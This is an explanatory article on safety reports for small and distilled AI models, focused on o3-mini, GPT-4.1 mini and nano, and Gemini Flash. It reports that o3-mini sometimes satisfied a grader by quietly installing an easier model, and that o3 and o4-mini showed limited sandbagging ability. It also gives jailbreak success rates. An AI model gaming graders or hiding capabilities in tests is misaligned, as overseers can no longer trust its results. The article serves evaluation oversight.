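# Safety Reports for Small, Cheap and Distilled Versions of Frontier AI Models

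## What small model variants are and which safety documents exist

AI developers usually sell their most capable model, the flagship, alongside smaller, faster and cheaper models from the same family. OpenAI has called these small variants mini, nano, Terra and Luna; Google uses Flash and Flash-Lite, and Anthropic uses Haiku. Before a release, developers test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and publish some of the results. Good tests are slow and expensive, so developers have an incentive to test only the flagship and apply the results to the rest of the family.

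In December 2025, Google relied on tests of the larger Gemini 3 Pro to assess Gemini 3 Flash. Those tests had found that Pro reached none of the levels of dangerous capability that Google treats as critical. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) argues that Flash was less capable than Pro and so unlikely to reach those levels either, and concludes that "we can rely on results reported for Gemini 3 Pro." Google published no dangerous-capability results for Flash itself. Whether a larger model's results are enough depends partly on how a developer makes a small model, and partly on what it has measured and disclosed.

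### How developers make a small variant

A language model is a neural network, and its parameters (or weights) are the numbers that training adjusts. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (word fragment) it processes, so a model with a tenth of the parameters costs very roughly a tenth as much to run.

The most direct way to get a small model is to train one from scratch. Developers can also use distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". The student may train on the teacher's finished answers or on the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token, which carry more information than the answer alone. In pruning, developers remove weights or whole layers that contribute little to a large model, then usually train what remains to recover some of the lost ability. Quantization keeps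 every parameter but stores each with fewer bits, which introduces some rounding error. Ten billion parameters take up 20 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 5 gigabytes at 4 bits.

Developers can combine these methods, and they often add reinforcement learning, which improves a model without changing its size by rewarding good answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company used reinforcement learning to train the full-size, mini and nano versions of its GPT-5 reasoning model.

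How far a test result carries over to a small variant depends on how the variant was made. A quantized copy is the tested model plus rounding error, so the old results should mostly hold. A distilled student is a different network trained to imitate the tested one, and a model trained from scratch may share little with the flagship beyond its data. Reinforcement learning can then make any of these better at tasks such as programming than anyone would predict from the parameter count.

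Outsiders can rarely tell which method a developer used. Google DeepMind described the architecture and training data of Gemini 3 Flash only by writing that the model is "based on Gemini 3 Pro" and referring readers to the Pro model's card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026), the card for a cheaper model meant for high-volume work such as translation, uses the same phrase. "Based on" could mean distillation, pruning or something else. Developers usually don't give parameter counts either. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) bars even the outside experts who review the company's risk reports from revealing a model's architecture, cost or size.

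That leaves price and speed as rough signs of size. A price includes a profit margin, and many modern networks use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so a cheap model can still be large. In practice, "small" describes a model's place in its developer's product range.

### What the documents contain

OpenAI and Anthropic publish a system card, their main public safety report on a model. Google publishes a model card, a shorter summary of a model's data, uses, limits and safety results. For some models it also publishes a framework report, which gives results against the company's own policy on dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, which Google relied on for Flash, covers weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation, and includes an exploratory look at misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not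 intend).

An addendum is a short supplement to an earlier report. Developers write one when they update a model or add a variant, though they don't always call it an addendum. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* is a follow-up system card for new versions of two models that the company had released in July. Anthropic publishes system cards for individual releases and also publishes Risk Reports that cover all its publicly deployed models at once. Under its policy, Risk Reports appear every three to six months.

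A full system card covers content-safety tests, dangerous-capability tests, any outside testers' findings, and safeguards. Content-safety tests deal with everyday misbehavior. For example, OpenAI checked whether the GPT-5 models produced forbidden content, could be jailbroken (prompted in ways that get around their refusals), followed malicious instructions hidden in web pages, flattered users, or made up facts. Dangerous-capability tests deal with rarer and much worse outcomes, and range from automated question sets to laboratory studies with human participants. Safeguards include training a model to refuse, automatic filters on its inputs and outputs, and account monitoring.

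In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each area of danger and its reasons for releasing the model. If the model is beyond a danger threshold, OpenAI also promises to publish information about the safeguards. But these promises apply to "major deployments", so they may not cover a small variant.

The Gemini 3 Flash card is much thinner. It has benchmark scores, five automated safety scores compared with the previous Flash model, a summary of testing by human specialists and one paragraph on dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind again referred readers to the Pro card for known limitations, risks and mitigations.

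Google did rerun the content-safety tests on Flash. This is worth doing even when a developer borrows everything else, because a model's behavior depends heavily on its training and is hard to predict from its size. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI found that its older small model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and the mini version of the GPT-5 reasoning model answered 22%. Yet o4-mini had a hallucination rate of 75%, compared with 26% for the newer model, mainly because the newer model left far more questions unanswered. The full-size GPT-5 reasoning model answered 55% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 40%, so its results would have poorly predicted those of either small model.

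### Capability thresholds

Whether a developer runs dangerous-capability tests on a small variant depends mostly on its safety framework, a published policy that names dangerous capabilities, the levels that matter and what the company must do at each. The three largest Western developers define those levels differently:

- OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In its framework, a "High" capability significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and a "Critical" one opens a route without precedent.
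- In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the main thresholds are "critical capability levels", at which a model without extra safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm; "tracked" levels cover lesser but still significant harm, and alert thresholds warn that a critical level may be near.
- Anthropic sets thresholds such as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons, and pairs each with the protections it plans for itself and those it recommends to the whole industry.

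OpenAI's definitions may change. The company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It still applied the existing levels the next month, when it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that a model had reached Critical for the first time, in cybersecurity.

Under all three companies' rules, a further model needs its own assessment when it is sufficiently more capable than models already tested. OpenAI assesses distilled models if they show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", and says in a footnote that a model it has distilled, fine-tuned or quantized from one below High capability will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. Google DeepMind fully assesses each new frontier model before its first external release, and reassesses later versions only if they have meaningful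 new abilities that could undermine the case for accepting the risk. Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analyzed, and expects to analyze similar models as a group.

A small variant released alongside or after its flagship will rarely meet any of these conditions. Developers therefore rely on the flagship's assessment by default, and a separate assessment has to be justified. This is circular, because a developer cannot notice an unexpected jump in capability without measuring something. Google DeepMind partly addresses the problem with a lighter check based on a model's origin, size and general benchmark scores, sometimes with a few automated tests for dangerous capabilities. However, it says only that it "may" run this check on models away from the frontier. At OpenAI, an internal group of company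 leaders decides ambiguous cases.

### Four ways of documenting a small variant

A developer can give the small variant its own report, as OpenAI did for o3-mini in January 2025 and Anthropic later did for Claude Haiku 4.5.

A developer can also write one report for the whole model family. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers the flagship Sol, the cheaper Terra and the cheapest, Luna. OpenAI treats all three as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. Family reports do not always give each model equal space. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI concentrated on the two main models and put the evaluations of the others in an appendix.

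A third possibility is a short addendum that relies on a reference model, an already tested model whose results the developer uses to judge another. The Gemini 3 Flash card is this kind of document despite its title, because on dangerous capabilities it only refers to the Pro report.

A developer can also publish nothing, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions in April 2025 without a system card. Within four months, a shared system card covered the nano version of GPT-5, and OpenAI listed GPT-4.1 nano as that model's predecessor.

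A document's title is thus a weak guide to the evidence in it, because a family report can contain full tests of every model in the family, while a card named after the small model can consist largely of cross-references. Readers can learn more by looking for the dangerous-capability tests that the developer ran on the small model itself.

### The reliance argument

Google's reasoning about Flash is an instance of a general inference, the reliance argument. Written out in full, it has four premises:

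1. The developer tested the reference model and found it below the capability threshold.
2. The small variant is no more capable than the reference model in each risk domain.
3. The developer tested the small variant with comparable effort to draw out its abilities.
4. The small variant's safeguards and conditions of use are no weaker than the reference model's.

If all four premises hold, the small variant is also below the threshold, and its release should add no danger that the developer has not already considered. Premises 1 and 2 support the claim about capability. Premise 3 is the reason to believe premise 2, and premise 4 is needed because a model's risk also depends on who can use it and under what controls.

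Premise 1 is false for a growing number of flagships. Once the reference model is rated High, as GPT-5.6 Sol is, its results cannot show that a smaller sibling is safe, and the footnote in OpenAI's framework no longer applies. The developer must then either test the sibling or assume it is High too and protect it accordingly. Even a clean result is provisional, because people keep finding better ways to use models after release. OpenAI therefore regards any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do. If the test of the reference model missed something, the conclusions about every model that relies on that test may be wrong too.

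Premise 2 specifies "in each risk domain" because a small model can be weaker than its flagship on average and still match it at one thing, such as finding software flaws. The choice of reference model also matters. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Flash significantly outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro, the larger model of the previous generation, so the older model's tests could not have shown that Gemini 3 Flash was safe.

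A small model's safety report can also rely on the assessment of a model that isn't a flagship. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* relies on the company's assessment of Gemini 3.7 Flash. If each version were compared only with the one before it, models could become much stronger over several releases without any one differing enough to trigger a new assessment. Google DeepMind guards against this by comparing each new version with the last one it fully assessed, which may not be the most recent release.

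Premise 3 is easy to overlook. To find a model's limits, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, using the highest-capability settings and the best available scaffolds (software that gives the model tools and lets it work through many steps). If a developer tests its flagship this way but gives the small variant only an ordinary automated quiz, the small variant will look weaker than it is. If the developer publishes no tests of the small variant's dangerous capabilities, outsiders can judge premise 2 only from general benchmarks and the developer's own statements.

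Developers also use the argument in the other direction. OpenAI did not rerun its content-safety tests on GPT-5's "pro" setting, which runs the same reasoning model with more parallel computation, because it considered the results from the ordinary setting "strong proxies". More computation normally makes a model more capable, so premise 2 does not support this use of the argument. It depends instead on both settings using the same model, and a flagship and its small variant usually have less in common than that.

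Premise 4 appears in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to a speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI. The speaker imagined a company training Anthropic's three model sizes, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, at once. If the company can show that Opus, the largest, is safe and applies similar mitigations to the other two, it has very little left to do for them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties, contains a related exemption. OpenAI sees no need to update its legally required model report for a model that is "similarly safe or safer".

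A small model may not have mitigations similar to the flagship's, however. A company may offer its cheap model to free users, let customers fine-tune it or release its weights for anyone to download, while keeping the flagship behind filters and account checks. OpenAI says that allowing fine-tuning or releasing weights can make an existing report on a model "no longer reasonably applicable", even when the model itself has not changed.

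## o3-mini: a small model with its own full system card

OpenAI released o3-mini on January 31, 2025. It was one of the company's reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. In a December 2024 post, quoted in LatestLY's *Sam Altman-Run OpenAI Unveils o3 and o3-mini Models for Public Safety Testing* (2024), OpenAI had called it "a faster, distilled version of o3". But o3 itself was not yet broadly available, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases o3-mini reasoning model following DeepSeek frenzy* (2025). OpenAI had not published a safety report on o3 either, so o3-mini could not rely on the larger model's report.

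The Decoder reported that developers paid $1.10 per million input tokens for o3-mini, 93% less than for the larger reasoning model o1. *OpenAI o3-mini* (2025), the launch post, announced that the daily limit for most paying ChatGPT users would rise from 50 messages with o1-mini to 150 with o3-mini. It also made o3-mini the first reasoning model available to free ChatGPT users. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had already released a free reasoning model, R1. OpenAI also reported that o3-mini at its medium effort setting matched o1 in math, coding and science. Many more people could therefore use a model about as good as o1 at technical work.

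### The scorecard

OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* (2025) is 37 pages long. Under the version of the Preparedness Framework then in force, OpenAI rated each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas. It rated o3-mini Low for cybersecurity and Medium for persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk.

OpenAI gave each model these ratings twice. The pre-mitigation rating was for a research version trained to help even with unsafe requests, and the post-mitigation rating was for the launched version, which had safety training. The two versions could behave very differently. On a task that involved ordering synthetic DNA through a web browser, the research version of o3-mini scored 92% and the launched version scored 0%, probably because it refused.

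Only a model's post-mitigation rating determined whether OpenAI could release it (Medium or below) or continue developing it (High or below). For o3-mini, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that recommends ratings, set the post-mitigation ratings equal to the pre-mitigation ones "to err on the side of caution". The model therefore qualified for release even though its ratings were not lowered to account for its safety training. The Medium rating for autonomy had little practical effect. Among the new precautions OpenAI listed, the most relevant to autonomy was studying how a model might copy itself out of the company's control or improve itself, in preparation for more capable models.

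These ratings come from a version of the framework that OpenAI replaced in April 2025. The new version no longer tracks persuasion or nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI also dropped the rule that barred it from releasing models rated High, and has since released small models with that rating, so a Medium rating from January 2025 has no equivalent on the later scale.

### The tests behind the autonomy rating

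Model autonomy covered the abilities an AI system would need to copy itself elsewhere, acquire money or computing power, or improve itself. OpenAI wrote that o3-mini was its first model to reach Medium here. The earlier cards bear this out, since the company had rated o1-preview, o1-mini and o1 Low. It ran five tests on o3-mini:

- **Interview questions.** OpenAI used 97 multiple-choice questions and 18 coding problems based on its interviews for research engineers. o3-mini solved 92% of the coding problems on a single try and matched o1 on the multiple-choice questions. OpenAI cautioned that such questions take about an hour, while real research projects take anywhere from a month to more than a year.
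- **SWE-bench Verified.** The model gets the code of a real software project and a description of a problem, and must write a fix without seeing the tests that will grade it. On 477 such tasks, o3-mini's best score was 61%.
- **Agentic tasks.** In a Linux terminal, the model must do jobs such as installing another language model and making it available over a network. o3-mini averaged 27% and o1 36%. On the hardest tasks, o3-mini sometimes satisfied the automatic grader, but staff who read the logs found major parts missing. In several runs it had quietly substituted an easier model for the one it was supposed to install.
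- **MLE-bench.** The model has 24 hours to build a machine-learning system for each of 75 past contests from the competition site Kaggle. Given ten attempts, o1-preview earned at least a bronze medal in 37% of them, more than ten points ahead of o3-mini.
- **OpenAI's own code changes.** The model must reproduce changes that OpenAI employees had made to the company's code. o3-mini scored 0%.

The agentic averages come from Zvi Mowshowitz's *o3-mini Early Days* (2025), a commentary on the release that reads them off the card's charts.

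OpenAI attributed the Medium rating to SWE-bench in particular, and that score depended heavily on the tools. With Agentless, an open-source scaffold, o3-mini solved 39% of the tasks, nine percentage points fewer than o1. With an internal OpenAI scaffold for repeatedly editing and debugging files, a slightly earlier version of o3-mini solved 61%. The launch post gives a third figure of about 49%. If OpenAI had used only Agentless, o3-mini would have looked weaker than o1, which was already rated Low, and might well have been rated Low too.

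The 0% score on OpenAI's own code changes has the opposite problem. The model kept calling a command-line tool that did not exist when it should have used Python, even after repeated corrections, and OpenAI suspected that this confusion explained the score. Mowshowitz noted that even the older GPT-4o had solved some of these tasks. The score is therefore weak evidence of whether o3-mini could do the work with tools it knew how to use. Yet OpenAI cited poor performance on tests of real machine-learning research as its reason for not rating the model High, and this was one of those tests. The MLE-bench result also supports that decision and doesn't have this flaw, so OpenAI was probably right, but it had less evidence than five tests would suggest.

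### Would o1's results have been enough?

The obvious reference model for o3-mini was o1, which was larger, was already on sale and had a recent safety report, OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (December 2024). The results in the two cards don't all favor the same model:

| Test | o3-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, Agentless scaffold | 39% | 48% |
| SWE-bench Verified, internal tools | 61% | not reported |
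| Agentic tasks | 27% | 36% |
| Hacking challenges, high-school level | 61% | 46% |
| Hacking challenges, college level | 21% | 13% |
| Hacking challenges, professional level | 21% | 13% |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 53% | 59% |
| BioLP-Bench (questions on laboratory protocols) | about 38% | 33–34% |
| Persuading another AI model to pay money, before safety training | 79% | 24% |

Biologists also compared the models' written answers with answers by human experts. The research version of o3-mini beat the experts on accuracy, clarity and ease of use in a laboratory more often than the research version of o1 did. o3-mini did about 10% worse than o1 on specialist nuclear and radiological questions.

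If o1 had been the reference model, the second premise of the reliance argument (that the small variant is no more capable in any risk domain) would have been false for hacking and for at least some of the biology and persuasion tests. Relying on o1 would still have given o3-mini the same rating in three of the four categories, because OpenAI rated both models Low for cybersecurity and Medium for biology and persuasion. On autonomy, o3-mini would have been rated Low instead of the Medium it received from its own tests.

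Part of that difference may come from how OpenAI tested o1. It used Agentless because o1 did not support tools for running code or editing files, so nobody knows what o1 would have scored with something like the internal scaffold. OpenAI also ran o1's dangerous-capability tests on a pre-launch version. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Mowshowitz objected that this version was substantially worse than the one on sale. Roon, an OpenAI employee who had defended the results online, conceded that the tests used an earlier checkpoint (a saved version of a model in training) that followed instructions less well. Roon said that OpenAI now had to write these cards too often to keep redoing them, and that the tests were meant to certify that a model was not dangerous, not to show off its abilities. The SWE-bench scores fit Mowshowitz's objection, since o1 scored 41% in its own card and 48%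 in the o3-mini card, where OpenAI took comparison scores from the latest versions of models on sale.

That defense works only if the tested version is strong enough to reveal a danger. A weaker checkpoint may lack an ability that the launched model has, which is a good reason to test a small variant directly even when a larger model's report is only eight weeks old.

### Outside testers

OpenAI had seven biologists use the research version of o3-mini for a week to answer questions relevant to biological weapons, and all seven found it significantly more useful than the internet alone. Ten nuclear and radiological experts held 123 conversations with the same version. They rated eight of these High, but additional reviewers later lowered all eight to Medium or Low.

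Red teamers, who try to provoke harmful answers, compared o3-mini with o1 and GPT-4o without knowing which model was which. o3-mini was rated safer than GPT-4o 73% to 83% of the time, depending on who judged, and level with o1. But Gray Swan, a company that runs public jailbreaking contests, found that users' attacks succeeded 3.6% of the time against o3-mini and 1.9% against o1.

The o3-mini card lists only one red-teaming group, Gray Swan. o1's card lists six, including METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems can work autonomously, and Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly pursue their own goals. The American and British governments' AI safety institutes also tested o1 before its release, as NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes. The o3-mini card mentions no government test. OpenAI wrote at launch that it had assessed o3-mini with the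 same approach as o1. This is largely true of its internal tests, but independent experts on autonomy had less of a role, and autonomy is the area where the rating went up.

OpenAI had also invited outside researchers to apply for early access, though its *Early access for safety testing* describes the program as no replacement for formal testing. A team from two Spanish universities took part and reported its results in *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini* (Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues, 2025). The team sent a test version 10,080 automatically written prompts on 14 kinds of harm, from animal abuse to terrorism. Another AI model sorted the replies, and the researchers checked by hand those it had marked unsafe or unclear. They confirmed 87 unsafe answers, most often on controversial political topics.

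That is under 1% of the prompts, but OpenAI's interface rejected 4,491 of them as policy violations, apparently before they reached the model, and the team counted these as safe. About 1.6% of the prompts that got through produced unsafe responses. The researchers did not know whether OpenAI would keep the filter after launch, and recommended rerunning the rejected prompts if OpenAI removed it. The study therefore could not show how safe o3-mini was without the filter. It ended on January 29, two days before the release, which left OpenAI little time to act on the results.

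### What the card left out

Mowshowitz found nothing in the o3-mini results worrying on their own, and objected mainly to what OpenAI had not tested. Days after o3-mini, the company launched deep research, a ChatGPT agent that searches the web and writes long reports. Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI should have run its dangerous-capability tests on that product too, because an agent can do much more than the bare model, and saw no sign that it had. According to OpenAI's *Deep research System Card*, which came out later, the company had run these tests before giving deep research to Pro subscribers, and did more testing before a wider release. But people outside the company could not see the results when the product launched. *Reasoning in High Gear*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the agent ran on o3, not o3-mini, so the flagship had reached paying users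 while the only system card for its generation was about the small model.

Another complaint was that OpenAI left o1 out of some comparisons. OpenAI advertised o3-mini as the equal of o1 on technical work, but compared its refusals, resistance to standard jailbreaks and hallucinations only with those of o1-mini and GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini. Mowshowitz wanted o1 included because people would use it and o3-mini for the same things. Where OpenAI did include o1, the difference could be large. On a test of social bias, o3-mini answered 82% of the ambiguous questions correctly, compared with 96% for o1.

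The card also relies on results from earlier versions of o3-mini. OpenAI ran the red teaming and two persuasion studies with human judges on a near-final checkpoint, and concluded that the results still held because later training made only small improvements. This inference is much safer than one from a different model, and OpenAI stated it openly.

### o1-mini and o4-mini in shared cards

The small reasoning models before and after o3-mini each shared a system card with a larger model. OpenAI first covered o1-mini in an *o1 System Card* from September 2024, alongside o1-preview, an early version of o1. It rated both models Medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, and Low for autonomy and cybersecurity.

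o1-mini got a real assessment in this card. OpenAI reported its hacking scores separately, and they were slightly higher than those of the near-final o1-preview at two of the three levels. METR and Apollo Research each tested both models, and Apollo found that o1-mini lacked most of the larger model's gains in reasoning about itself and about others. When outside testers used automated methods to rewrite requests that the models had refused, o1-preview resisted 44% of the time and o1-mini only 15%. The two models had identical danger ratings, so a reader who saw only the ratings would have missed how much easier the small one was to jailbreak. Some work covered only the larger model. For example, OpenAI searched about 100,000 of o1-preview's answers for signs of deception and reported no such search for o1-mini.

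The December card, which OpenAI introduced as a report on both o1 and o1-mini, has much less on the small model. It includes o1-mini in the tests of forbidden content, jailbreaks and hallucinations, and in some dangerous-capability charts for comparison. OpenAI referred readers to the September card for o1-mini's formal assessment. METR, Apollo and the government institutes tested only o1 in the new outside tests. This was reasonable because o1-mini had been on sale since September, but a card that names a small model in its introduction may not include new tests of it.

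In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini together. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the first under the new framework, reports that neither model reached High in any of the three tracked categories. Irregular, an outside security company, tested the hacking abilities of both the large model and the small one, and found that both showed some strategic planning. The programmer Simon Willison noted in the blog post *21st April 2025* that both models also showed a limited ability to sandbag, meaning to hide what they can do during a safety test. If a small model can do that, low scores are weaker evidence that it is safe. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI model to date* reported a more general warning from METR that testing before release is not enough by itself to manage risk.

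The new ratings are also less informative about small models. Under the old scale, o3-mini was rated Medium on autonomy, up from Low for earlier models. Now a model that is "not High" could be anywhere below the High threshold, and only the test results can show how close it is. The o4-mini card included such results, but GPT-4.1 mini and nano came out the same month without a card.

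## GPT-4.1 mini and nano: a release without a system card

OpenAI released GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano on April 14, 2025, two days before it released o3 and o4-mini with a shared system card. None of the three GPT-4.1 models is a reasoning model. At first only developers could use them, through OpenAI's API (the interface that lets other software call a model). OpenAI told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would get no separate system card. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API*, covers coding, instruction following, long documents, images and prices, but has no section on safety.

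Some people had already used GPT-4.1 without knowing it. Willison noted that a presenter at the launch let slip the model's code name, Quasar. For the previous two weeks, an anonymous model of that name had been available on OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models.

### How the small models compared with GPT-4o

GPT-4o was OpenAI's earlier flagship and had a system card. OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 mini as matching or beating it on tests of intelligence, at nearly half the delay and 83% less cost. The launch post includes these scores:

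| Test | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 49.6% | 29.4% | 13.1% | 8.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 65.0% | 50.3% | 46.0% | 40.2% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 87.5% | 80.1% | 85.7% | 82.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 23.6% | not reported | 33.2% | 8.7% |
| Aider polyglot (code edits in several languages) | 31.6% | 6.2% | 18.2% | 2.7% |
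| OpenAI's hard instruction-following test | 45.1% | 31.6% | 29.2% | 27.2% |
| MathVista (math with images) | 73.1% | 56.2% | 61.4% | 56.5% |
| Tau-bench retail (customer service with tools) | 55.8% | 22.6% | 60.3% | 44.0% |

In OpenAI's post, GPT-4.1 mini beat GPT-4o on 20 of the 25 scores given for both. It lost on multilingual knowledge, SWE-bench and all three tests of using software tools. OpenAI reported in a footnote that GPT-4o's science score rises from about 46% to 54% with the more forgiving answer-reading method used for GPT-4.1. That would cut mini's lead on the science test from 19 points to 11 and put nano behind GPT-4o.

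The mini also performed close to the full-size GPT-4.1. Mowshowitz's *GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade* quotes results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gave both models an overall score of 53. Yet developers paid $0.40 per million input tokens for the mini and $2.00 for the full model. Epoch AI, a research group, put the full model's price 20% below GPT-4o's, which implies about $2.50 for GPT-4o.

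OpenAI called nano its cheapest model ever, at $0.10 per million input tokens. Nano scored below GPT-4o mini on 16 of the 24 results that OpenAI published for both, including every test of tool use, although OpenAI wrote that the new models outperformed GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini "across the board".

The two small models therefore needed different reference models. An assessment of GPT-4o would probably have been enough for nano, which was weaker than GPT-4o on nearly everything. Mini was usually stronger than GPT-4o, so OpenAI needed to compare it with a newer and more capable model, but did not publicly name one in April.

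### OpenAI's explanation and the critics

CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson, when asked about the policy, pointed to two documents. The first was the new Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had published the day after it released GPT-4.1. It covers deployments that have "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" and pose risks that an existing safeguards report does not address. The second was a 2023 blog post in which OpenAI had promised to prioritize safety testing only for models more powerful overall than the industry's frontier.

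OpenAI had a reasonable case under the 2023 standard for releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card. The model trailed o1 in math and science, and Interconnects' *OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and separating the API from ChatGPT* judged that none of OpenAI's recent releases were "particularly frontier-shifting", because other models offered similar performance for the money. But OpenAI called GPT-4.1 "a leading model for coding", and its developer page, *GPT-4.1*, labels it the company's "smartest non-reasoning model". The 2023 standard also doesn't explain why OpenAI had earlier given o3-mini a full system card, since that model was not clearly ahead of the whole industry either.

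Mowshowitz thought the models added very little risk to what was already available and that safety testers were presumably busy with o3 and o4-mini, but objected that outsiders had to assume all this. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether it had applied its usual safeguards to GPT-4.1 or whether they had worked, and a faster, cheaper model can make some kinds of misuse practical for the first time. "I assume. But, I don't know," Mowshowitz wrote. Even one sentence from OpenAI saying its tests had found no added risk would have been better than nothing.

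Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, made a related complaint about the new framework, which dropped an earlier commitment to test fine-tuned models. He accepted that people could disagree about whether such tests were needed, and thought it better to drop a commitment than to leave it in place and ignore it. But he wanted OpenAI "to be clearer about having backed off this previous commitment."

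Dominik Jurinčić, a data scientist at the security company SplxAI, objected to the mismatch between OpenAI's marketing and its safety policy. OpenAI repeatedly compared GPT-4.1 with GPT-4o, its most popular model among businesses, so Jurinčić expected many of them to switch to GPT-4.1. OpenAI also planned to withdraw GPT-4.5 from the API within three months and recommended GPT-4.1 as a cheaper replacement. Developers who followed this advice moved from a model with a system card to one without.

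I think this is the most persuasive criticism, because it applies even if GPT-4.1 isn't close to any danger threshold. A business that replaces one model with another needs to know whether the new one refuses, leaks data or follows instructions differently.

### The move into ChatGPT

On May 14, a month after releasing them to developers, OpenAI brought GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini to ChatGPT. Paying users could select the full model. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the mini replaced GPT-4o mini for everyone, and free users would get it whenever they reached their limit on GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 nano remained available only through the API.

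OpenAI now said more specifically that GPT-4.1 had no system card because it introduced no new modality (a kind of input or output, such as sound) and was less capable than o3. It also wrote that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini had gone through "standard safety evaluations", and directed readers to its *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), a web page it opened that day.

The hub has four kinds of test: whether a model refuses forbidden requests, resists jailbreaks, gets facts right, and puts a developer's or OpenAI's instructions ahead of a user's when they conflict. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reported the scores for the full GPT-4.1, and eWeek's *How OpenAI Says Its New Safety Hub* (2025) gave the range across the OpenAI models listed there:

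| Test | GPT-4.1 | Range across OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| StrongReject (automated jailbreaks) | 0.23 | 0.23–0.85 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 0.96 | 0.90–1.00 |
| SimpleQA accuracy (short factual questions) | 0.40 | 0.09–0.59 |
| PersonQA accuracy (facts about people) | 0.63 | 0.17–0.70 |
| Following system over user instructions | 0.71 | 0.50–0.85 |

GPT-4.1 scored 0.23 on StrongReject, the lowest of any model on the hub and below both GPT-4o mini and o3. The test is close to a worst case because it counts only the most effective tenth of jailbreak techniques for each forbidden request. GPT-4.1 stayed safe against them about a quarter of the time.

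This weakness did not show up in ordinary refusal tests. GPT-4.1 scored 0.99 on the standard set of forbidden requests. On a harder set it scored 0.86, compared with 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for GPT-4.5 in OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*. From those results alone, GPT-4.1 would have seemed slightly safer than the models it replaced.

The hub was an improvement on April, when OpenAI had published no safety results for the GPT-4.1 family. But it contains no tests of biological, chemical or hacking ability. OpenAI described it as a "snapshot" and advised people to read it alongside its system cards and Preparedness Framework assessments, neither of which it had published for GPT-4.1.

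### What outsiders measured

SplxAI ran one of the first outside comparisons of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. It set up a financial-advice chatbot with 11 security rules, using the same instructions it had written for GPT-4o, and ran more than 1,000 simulated cases on topics such as data leaks and harmful content. SplxAI concluded that GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow intentional misuse. Adding OpenAI's recommended wording to the old instructions did not help, and sometimes raised the error rate. Writing new instructions from scratch worked better but took four to five hours.

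OpenAI had warned at launch that GPT-4.1 could take instructions more literally, which may explain much of the result. SplxAI also sells security testing, and its test measured one chatbot, not the model's most dangerous abilities. The test is still useful evidence of what happens when a business switches models but keeps its old instructions, as many do.

Promptfoo, which makes security-testing tools, tested the small model directly for its *GPT-4.1 mini Security Report*. It ran over 1,600 automated probes in 39 categories, and the mini passed 25.9% on average. That average combines serious failures with less serious ones involving brand image, where the mini passed only 4%. Without the same figure for GPT-4o mini, it is hard to tell whether the new model was worse than the old one.

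*Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, including the full-size GPT-4.1, on weapons-related requests. GPT-4.1 gave unsafe answers to 27% of plain requests, below the median of 34%.

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models in simulated scenarios. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that none of the models seemed seriously misaligned and that o3 behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more readily with misuse, such as requests for detailed help with making drugs.

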